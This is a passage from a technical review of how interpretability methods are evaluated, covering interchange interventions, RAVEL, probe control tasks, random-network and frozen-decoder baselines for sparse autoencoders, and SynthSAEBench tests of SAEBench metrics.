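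In its full form, causal scrubbing treats every path from input to output separately, because the same component may receive different information along different paths. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. If a path can go through a layer or around it, a network with 24 layers has about 17 million paths.

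Passing the test does not prove that the hypothesis is the only correct one. A vaguer hypothesis that treats fewer inputs as equivalent allows fewer swaps, so it passes more easily. A hypothesis that treats every input as different allows no swaps, so it can't fail and explains nothing.

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Causal abstraction compares the network with a simpler algorithm that is supposed to describe it. For the two-name task, the algorithm might have two steps:

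1. Determine whether the repeated name came first or second.
2. Output the name in the other position.

Researchers align the variable from the first step with part of the network's activations, such as a direction. They then make the same change to the algorithm and the network. In the original sentence, Mary comes first and John, the repeated name, comes second, so the algorithm outputs "Mary". If the variable's value comes instead from another sentence, where the repeated name is first, the algorithm outputs the second name in the original sentence, "John". An interchange intervention makes this change in the network by patching in the corresponding part of its activations from the other sentence, and the network should also answer "John".

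Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such changes for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Wu and colleagues say that at 100 per cent the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions tested. The limit to tested interventions matters because an intervention can create behaviour that does not occur in a normal run, as happened with the MLP direction in the previous dispute.

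An alignment map matches activations to variables. Most studies use linear maps and so look for variables along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

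Roughly, the map can do the computation itself. If every prompt produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the prompt from them, compute the algorithm's output after the change, and select activations that make the network produce that output. The network would then pass every interchange test even if it computed nothing resembling the algorithm's variables.

Requiring the map to be linear makes it possible for the test to fail, but it also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If some variables are stored nonlinearly, the test may miss them even though the network uses them. More complicated maps would find more of these variables, but also more false matches. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity without an assumption about how networks encode information. High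 accuracy is therefore more convincing when the map is simple and works on sentences it wasn't trained on.

### RAVEL

Most of these tests ask whether an edit has the intended effect. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also tests whether the edit leaves other information alone. It uses entities with several known attributes. For example, the model may know the country Paris is in and the language people speak there. To test whether a group of SAE latents represents the country, researchers would proceed as follows:

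1. Check that the model correctly completes prompts about the country and language of Paris and Tokyo.
2. Choose the latents that supposedly carry the country, using other cities.
3. Run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the activations of those latents on the city's name.
4. Run it on "Paris is in the country of", replacing the same latents' activations on "Paris" with the recorded ones. The model should now answer "Japan".
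5. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. RAVEL averages the two. Editing nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 100 per cent. Replacing everything the model has stored about Paris with what it has stored about Tokyo might give the reverse. Both results average 50 per cent, so a method has to score well above that to show that it separates the attributes.

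The isolation score assumes that the model stores the attributes separately. If the model computes the language from the country, changing the country to Japan should also change the language to Japanese. A set of latents that perfectly captured the model's country variable would then get a lower isolation score in step 5. A low score can therefore mean either that the latents mix two variables or that one of the model's variables depends on the other.

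RAVEL compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B. The best was a version of DAS trained to change the target attribute while preserving the others. Unlike an SAE, DAS learns from labelled examples, so the comparison favours it when the attributes are known in advance. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also casts doubt on how useful SAEs are for locating known causal variables. It supports earlier findings in favour of attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output. MIB is meant to keep adding new methods, so these conclusions may not hold for later SAEs. They also don't show how well SAEs can discover unlabelled variables.

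## Would a random network or a random dictionary score as well?

A RAVEL score of 0.72 means little unless we know what an SAE could score without having learned anything. Researchers can measure this with a null model, a comparison case in which the thing they are testing for cannot be present. Training an SAE on a language model with random weights shows which scores don't depend on anything the language model learned. Fitting a partly random SAE to a trained language model shows which scores don't depend on the SAE having learned a good dictionary.

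### Random labels for probes

Probes raised this problem before SAEs did. A probe that predicts parts of speech accurately may have found grammatical information in the activations, or it may simply have memorised the usual tag of each word. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition, for example. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as

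selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the largest can learn random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that the network represents grammar. Which layer looks better can also depend on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher on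 accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a control task may be trivial and unlike language. It gives each word the same tag everywhere, while a real word's tag can depend on its context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the language model with a random one. A high control score therefore reflects the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise, and low selectivity may mean only that the model keeps words easy to tell apart.

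### Random weights for saliency maps

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested these maps in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down. In the second, they trained the classifier on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise them. A map that stays the same in the first test can't depend on what the classifier learned, and one that stays the same in the second can't depend on the relationship between images and labels.

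Maps based on plain gradients changed in both tests, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the old and new signed values had fallen to zero almost at once. The outline came from the photograph, but anyone judging by eye would have thought the map still explained the classifier.

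### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weights test to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and kept 32 of them active at a time. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer).

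| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Learned |
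| Control | Learned | A new random vector each time a token occurs |

Only the second and third versions contain no learned features. The fourth keeps the learned embeddings, which may already place related words close together. Even the third keeps the overall scale of the trained weights, which may be why the re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents and then, in the fuzzing test, used each label to predict whether marked tokens activate the latent. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the other models, the random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control, both on the fuzzing test and in how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations. Loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's predictive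 ability survives the reconstruction, can't be compared in this way because a random model predicts badly with or without an SAE.

Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and four active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly less well than the standard SAE, but its labels got about the same fuzzing score.

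The control keeps the trained model's weights but makes the embeddings inconsistent, and a language model could hardly describe the resulting latents. It could describe the latents well when the weights were random but the embeddings were consistent. The average fuzzing score therefore seems to depend more on whether a word enters the network in the same form each time than on whether the network has learned anything in training.

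### Similar scores, simpler latents

Heap and colleagues had expected latents from random networks to be simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. If *p*(*v*) is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *v* in its strongest examples, the token entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

With base-2 logarithms, a latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

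This measure did separate trained networks from random ones. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. Sample latents from the random versions of Pythia-6.9B fired on "tasks", "small" and "papers", while one from the trained version fired on words in phrases like "Economic Development Authority".

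High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The control had consistently high entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens. The trained Pythia-6.9B differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and accurate labels. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its label tended to be. An average over all latents hides this difference, because a label for a single word scores at least as well as a label for an idea. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to label, and the language model that judges the label can easily predict where it fires. Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the study's first version, gave the same explanation.

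The labels of the random networks' latents can be accurate, but an accurate label doesn't show that the network has learned something. For example, if a latent in a random network fires on the word "tasks", then "the word 'tasks'" is a correct description of it.

### Where a random network gets its structure

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the good scores. One is that text is already sparse, since any given word or subject is absent from most passages, and a random network preserves that sparsity. Suppose that the input to a layer is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a list of variables, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random weight matrix *W* turns this into

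*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same few variables are active on the same inputs, so an SAE can look for the columns of *WD* instead of those of *D*. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear steps in real layers, such as ReLU. In a small example with three sparse variables and two dimensions, Heap and colleagues found that the structure was still visible after the data passed through a random network with a ReLU layer.

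The second explanation is that random networks make activations sparser than their inputs. Heap and colleagues passed several kinds of data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the results. Word vectors became easier to reconstruct from sparse latents after the network. Random noise was at first much harder to reconstruct sparsely than data they had built from sparse features, but after the network it was almost as easy.

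Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more for language models. Amplified sparsity could help explain why SAEs reconstruct random networks' activations well, but the accurate labels more probably come from structure already in the text. Sparse activations made from noise have no connection with particular words, so a language model labeling them would have nothing to describe. The control's near-chance scores support this, although the control passed noise through learned weights, not random ones.

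### Cases where training makes a clear difference

Heap and colleagues discuss two other studies that found large differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a version of it with random weights, and the two differed clearly in their auto-interpretability scores. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion, many latents in the random version fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense.

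Model size may explain some of the disagreement. Heap and colleagues also got relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Their larger models also had larger SAEs. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for Pythia-70M has about 33,000 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000, enough for several per token. SAE size can't be the whole explanation, because making the SAE for Pythia-160M up to eight times as large barely changed how the random and trained versions compared.

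The other contrary result is from a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, which preceded their SAEBench and found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are sparse. A word like "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be. A simpler reason may be that no single token shows whether a knight is on a particular square. That depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a network that hasn't learned to track the board has little for an SAE to find. If so, random networks will score well on concepts that are close to individual words and badly on concepts that a model has to compute, and accurate labels for the computed concepts would be much better evidence of learning.

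Another way to tell trained networks from random ones is to train several SAEs on the same activations and check whether they find the same latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) did this for GPT-2, using SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction there. For the trained model, about half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in 5 per cent or fewer. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable group shrank sharply and most latents were unstable, but labels could still get high detection scores.

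This independently confirms that good labels don't require a trained model. Stability distinguishes the two networks better, but it measures agreement between SAEs, not learning. Each of these SAEs had 16,384 latents, about a third as many as there are tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If the random network's activations mostly reflect individual tokens, agreement might be low simply because different SAEs represent different tokens or groups of tokens.

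### Freezing part of the dictionary

A random network tests what the language model's training contributed, but the SAE is still free to learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses this by training SAEs on the activations of ordinary models while preventing part of each SAE from learning. It uses three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps the random directions that its latents write. The encoder, which decides when they fire, learns normally.
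- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random directions that its latents respond to. Training sets only how strong a response must be for the latent to fire, and what the latent writes.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The table shows results at an L0 of 160 for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Sparse probing uses the single best latent for each concept.

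| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL test). But no single baseline matches them on all three. The interpretability and RAVEL scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the sparse-probing score comes from the fully frozen one.

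The fully frozen decoder is much worse at reconstruction. In JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, freezing the decoder lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, nearly tripling the unexplained share. On RAVEL, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 at the higher L0 values, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE. Since editing nothing scores 0.5, the frozen decoder achieved about a third to a half of the trained SAE's improvement. Even the frozen decoder had some information about the data, because the researchers drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions tended to point where the activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell further, to 0.430.

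Sparse probing is the only test in the table where the SAE with a frozen decoder scores nearly as well as the trained SAE. Guessing would score 0.5, and the frozen-decoder SAE retains 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over that baseline. The test depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder can still learn, and not on what they add to the reconstruction. It also picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and the researchers note that with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance. A single latent's sparse-probing score is therefore poor evidence that its decoder direction is meaningful.

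### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE on most of the tests, so how to interpret the whole study depends on how much that decoder can learn. The following calculation is this reference's own. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed target averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√2,304, or 0.021. The highest of 73,728 such values is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above 0, or 0.09. In a completely frozen decoder, therefore, even the latent closest to a given feature is almost at right angles to it.

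A soft-frozen latent can turn until its cosine similarity to its starting direction falls to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. If it starts with a similarity of *c* to the target and turns straight towards it, it reaches

0.8*c* + 0.6√(1 − *c*²)

The latent closest to a feature starts at a cosine similarity of 0.09 with it and can reach 0.67. A typical latent starts at 0 and can reach 0.6, which is 29 standard deviations above chance. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn to point roughly towards almost any feature, though it can't match one exactly.

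The researchers instead infer that the SAE must succeed by combining nearly random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments", because they calculate that the chance of a given feature's direction lying within reach of any latent is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But the calculation rules out only an exact match, and in 2,304 dimensions a 37-degree change is large enough to turn a direction unrelated to a feature into one that partly represents it.

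The paper's tests of stricter limits show what these adjustments contribute. The table's second column comes from the calculation above, with the limit changed. All the SAEs started from directions drawn uniformly at random.

| Lowest similarity to the starting direction | Highest similarity to a given target | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
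| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting the directions turn by at most 18 degrees, the limit in the second row, closes about three fifths of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and fully trained decoders, and three quarters of the gap on RAVEL. These gains come from learning, because the frozen decoder starts from the same kind of random directions and differs only in that they stay fixed. The RAVEL and sparse-probing scores are stable between limits of 0.8 and 0.95, which the researchers take as a sign that these tests are insensitive to learned directions. The first row supports this for sparse probing, where the completely frozen decoder does no worse than the soft-frozen ones, but not for RAVEL, where it does worse.

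Ordinary SAEs seem to go through a similar stage. After 5 per cent of its training, an unrestricted JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting points. The soft-frozen decoder therefore resembles an SAE early in training more than it resembles a random dictionary. Its results are evidence that a latent can have an accurate label and take part in successful edits while its direction matches no feature closely, but not that a dictionary that has learned nothing would do as well.

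### What random firing patterns can achieve

The frozen encoder is a stricter test of interpretability because the auto-interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, which this baseline sets almost entirely at random. About 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. That is strikingly high for random directions, but well below the fully trained SAE, which averaged 0.90. Since the other 70 per cent scored 0.7 or less, the frozen encoder's average can't be higher than about 0.79.

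This is probably because a language model places similar texts close together, which is also why Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent random directions in BERT. A well-labelled latent in a frozen encoder can therefore reflect something the language model learned, even though the SAE didn't learn to find it. So neither null model can replace the other. A latent can outscore a random dictionary even if its concept comes straight from the words of the text, and it can outscore a random network even if many other directions would have served equally well.

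### Do the results hold elsewhere?

The researchers repeated the comparison on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. On the Gemma layer, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE had a larger lead in sparse probing, scoring 0.806 against 0.758 for the best baseline. On the Llama layer, its lead was only 0.014. RAVEL was uninformative on both layers because all the SAEs, trained and baseline, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, about the same as editing nothing. The baselines matched the trained SAEs there only because none of the SAEs could do the task.

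The researchers compared fully trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times on each measure, across all three layers and both SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on RAVEL. The remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the two are equal, because a moderate difference could easily go undetected with only three training runs per SAE.

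The paper presents its findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. It recommends training all three baselines on the same data as any new SAE design and comparing their scores on each measure separately. But a large gap would show only that learning had improved the score. Testing directly whether an SAE has found the variables a model uses requires data in which those variables are known.

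## Do good scores mean that the model's true features were found?

Nobody has a list of the variables that a real language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against one. With artificial data, they can make the list themselves by choosing a set of directions. They add a few of these directions together to make each activation vector, then train SAEs on the vectors alone. They can then check how many of the directions each SAE finds, and whether the SAEs with the best scores find the most.

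### Recovering 3,200 hidden features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which tested SAEs with parts frozen at random values, also reports an experiment of this kind. The true features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation contained 20 of them on average, at strengths close to 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data. A true feature counted as matched if its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder direction reached 0.8.

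In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from 6.3 per cent of activations down to about 1 in 300,000. Although all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent.

Nearly all the recovered features were common. If a feature has strength *c* and occurs in a share *p* of inputs, a latent that reconstructs it lowers the average squared error by at most about *pc*². The strengths here were similar, so reconstructing a feature that occurs 1,000 times as often can lower the training loss by about 1,000 times as much. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences.

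There were still enough latents for every feature to have one. But a latent may be more useful for a combination of common features than for a rare feature. Two features that each occur in 6.3 per cent of inputs occur together in about 0.4 per cent, which is nine times as often as the median feature occurs. With a latent for the pair, the SAE can represent both features using one of its 20 active latents instead of two, and use the other to reduce the remaining error.

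Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because three of the designs also failed when every feature was equally common. In that test, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The other three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched 3 out of 3,200. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit of 20 latents on every input. The other designs control sparsity less rigidly, which allows more solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong directions.

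The test is hard because the feature directions are not orthogonal. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in absolute value, so 20 active features together add noise of about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the projection onto any other feature. A feature that is present adds about 1 to its own projection. With more than 3,000 absent features, some will look present by chance on nearly every input. Real models have many more dimensions, so these recovery rates may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that an SAE can explain two thirds of the variance while finding almost none of the true features.

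### A larger artificial model

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data that look more like a language model's activations. The standard version has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. A few features are very common and most are rare. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its parent does and none of its siblings do. For instance, "poodle" would require "dog" and exclude "terrier". Some features also tend to occur together for reasons unrelated to the trees.

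The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores compare them with the truth. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/*m*) Σ |cos(*w*ⱼ, *d*ᵢ)|

Here *w*ⱼ is a latent's decoder direction, *d*ᵢ is the direction of the true feature paired with it, and *m* is the number of pairs. Random directions would have an MCC of about 0.15. The second score is the average F1 of the latents as detectors of their closest true features, so it measures when the latents fire rather than how well their decoder directions match.

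No design detected the features very well. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Raising L0 increased the latents' sensitivity and lowered their precision, as it does in real models.

Matching pursuit SAEs showed the widest gap between reconstruction and recovery. They pick the latent that best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. They explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. The more flexible search apparently found combinations of latents that fitted the overlaps between features instead of the features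 themselves.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs are at fault, not the assumption that features are directions, because the data were built to satisfy that assumption. This is fair, although the SAEs are too small to represent every feature, which encourages latents that mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as part of the problem that better SAEs must solve. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so their settings are partly guesses.

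The results also depend on how researchers train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a separate run on the same artificial model, with the settings from its own experiment. The similarity below is between each true feature and its nearest latent, so unlike MCC, it allows several features to share a latent.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
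|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here, though they came first in the original study. Explained variance ranks the designs almost exactly as recovery does, so it has some use for comparing SAEs. But a high value doesn't show that an SAE found the true features, since JumpReLU explained 84 per cent of the variance with a similarity of only 0.44. The ranking also fails when a design such as matching pursuit reconstructs well for the wrong reason.

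### Two scores based on removing a concept

Other scores might be more reliable than reconstruction. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the main quality scores in SAEBench. Two of these scores come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, and measure whether an SAE can remove one concept without damaging others.

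Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut. In one version, researchers train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the probe can rely on gender. They find the *N* latents most closely associated with gender, set them to zero, and test the probe on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

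SCR = (*A*ablated − *A*biased) / (*A*oracle − *A*biased)

*A*biased is the probe's accuracy before the ablation, and *A*ablated is its accuracy afterwards. *A*oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced examples. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the ablation has raised accuracy by half the difference between *A*biased and *A*oracle, so SCR is 0.5.

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) needs no misleading shortcut. Researchers train a separate probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. They zero the *N* latents that matter most to one probe and compare the effects:

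TPP = (fall in that probe's accuracy) − (average fall in the other probes' accuracy)

If the nurse probe loses 0.30 and the other three lose 0.05 on average, TPP is 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents by multiplying how far each one's decoder direction points along the probe's weights by how much more strongly it fires on the target class than on other text.

### Which scores follow the truth?

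Chanin recreated these tests on SynthSAEBench. A sparse-probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or two particular features are active together. He ran the tests on 35 SAEs, made up of five designs at seven L0 levels, and ranked the SAEs by each score and by how well they recovered the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

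| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
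| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. Its scores tracked MCC more closely than they tracked F1, which is surprising because the test uses only the latents' activations, not their directions. Chanin explains that the probe can set its own threshold, so latents that fire too often can still do well on probing, but not on F1. A good sparse-probing score is therefore some evidence that an SAE's directions are close to true ones, but weaker evidence that its latents fire at the right times. Part of the correlation may come from sparsity, since the 35 SAEs differ in L0 and MCC tends to rise with L0. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so scores this high can't separate good SAEs from mediocre ones.

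TPP had no relationship with MCC at its usual setting of 10 latents. With 500 latents the correlation was positive, but it was even higher (+0.71) in a control test on features too rare for the SAEs to have latents for. TPP seems to depend as much on how latents mix features as on whether they match them.

When Chanin removed 500 latents, SCR's correlation with recovery of the true features changed sign, so SAEs that had recovered them better tended to score worse. Even with 10 latents removed, a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the first 4,096 true directions and their exact activations scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

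The fixed number of removals may explain both results. In a perfect dictionary, a single latent carries the unwanted feature, so removing ten latents also deletes nine others, which may carry information the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature over ten latents loses less of this other information. Removing 500 latents deletes an eighth of the dictionary, which would penalise a well-organised dictionary even more.

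Chanin also repeated the tests on three variants of the artificial data. At 10 latents, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from +0.90 when features varied more in strength to −0.10 when they fired more often. He takes this as further evidence against SCR, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. With five, swapping first and last place in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to −0.6, so chance could explain much of the range.

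The table omits two of the most widely used scores, auto-interpretability and RAVEL. Auto-interpretability needs text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers researchers can edit. SynthSAEBench has neither, so nobody has checked either score against known features in this way.

### What a shuffled decoder reveals

Some scores can't detect wrong directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the latents of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so each latent fired exactly as before but wrote another latent's direction. He also tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

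| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The sparse probing and auto-interpretability scores didn't change, because neither metric uses the decoder. The RAVEL, SCR and TPP scores all collapsed. SCR and TPP can therefore detect a ruined dictionary, even though they are unreliable for ranking SAEs that work.

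### How much of a difference is noise?

Researchers who develop SAEs usually compare designs that are nearly as good as each other, so the size of random variation matters. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed that governs choices such as which examples or latents to sample. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about

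2.78 × √2 × *s* = 3.93*s*

before the difference is significant at the 95 per cent level. The factor 2.78 allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 113 tasks | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
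| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The second row uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, and its threshold is about a ninth of the threshold for the original five datasets. For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the average score.

Repeating a test on one SAE leaves out another source of variation, which is that training the same design twice gives two different SAEs. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three training runs each, and scored each run at nine points during training. He then split each score's variance into three parts and calculated

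share = *V*version / (*V*version + *V*run + *V*checkpoint)

In the original sparse-probing test with one latent, the training run accounted for 71 per cent of the variance in scores, the point in training for 24 per cent and the version for 5 per cent. If each version were trained only once, the highest score would mostly reflect chance differences between runs.

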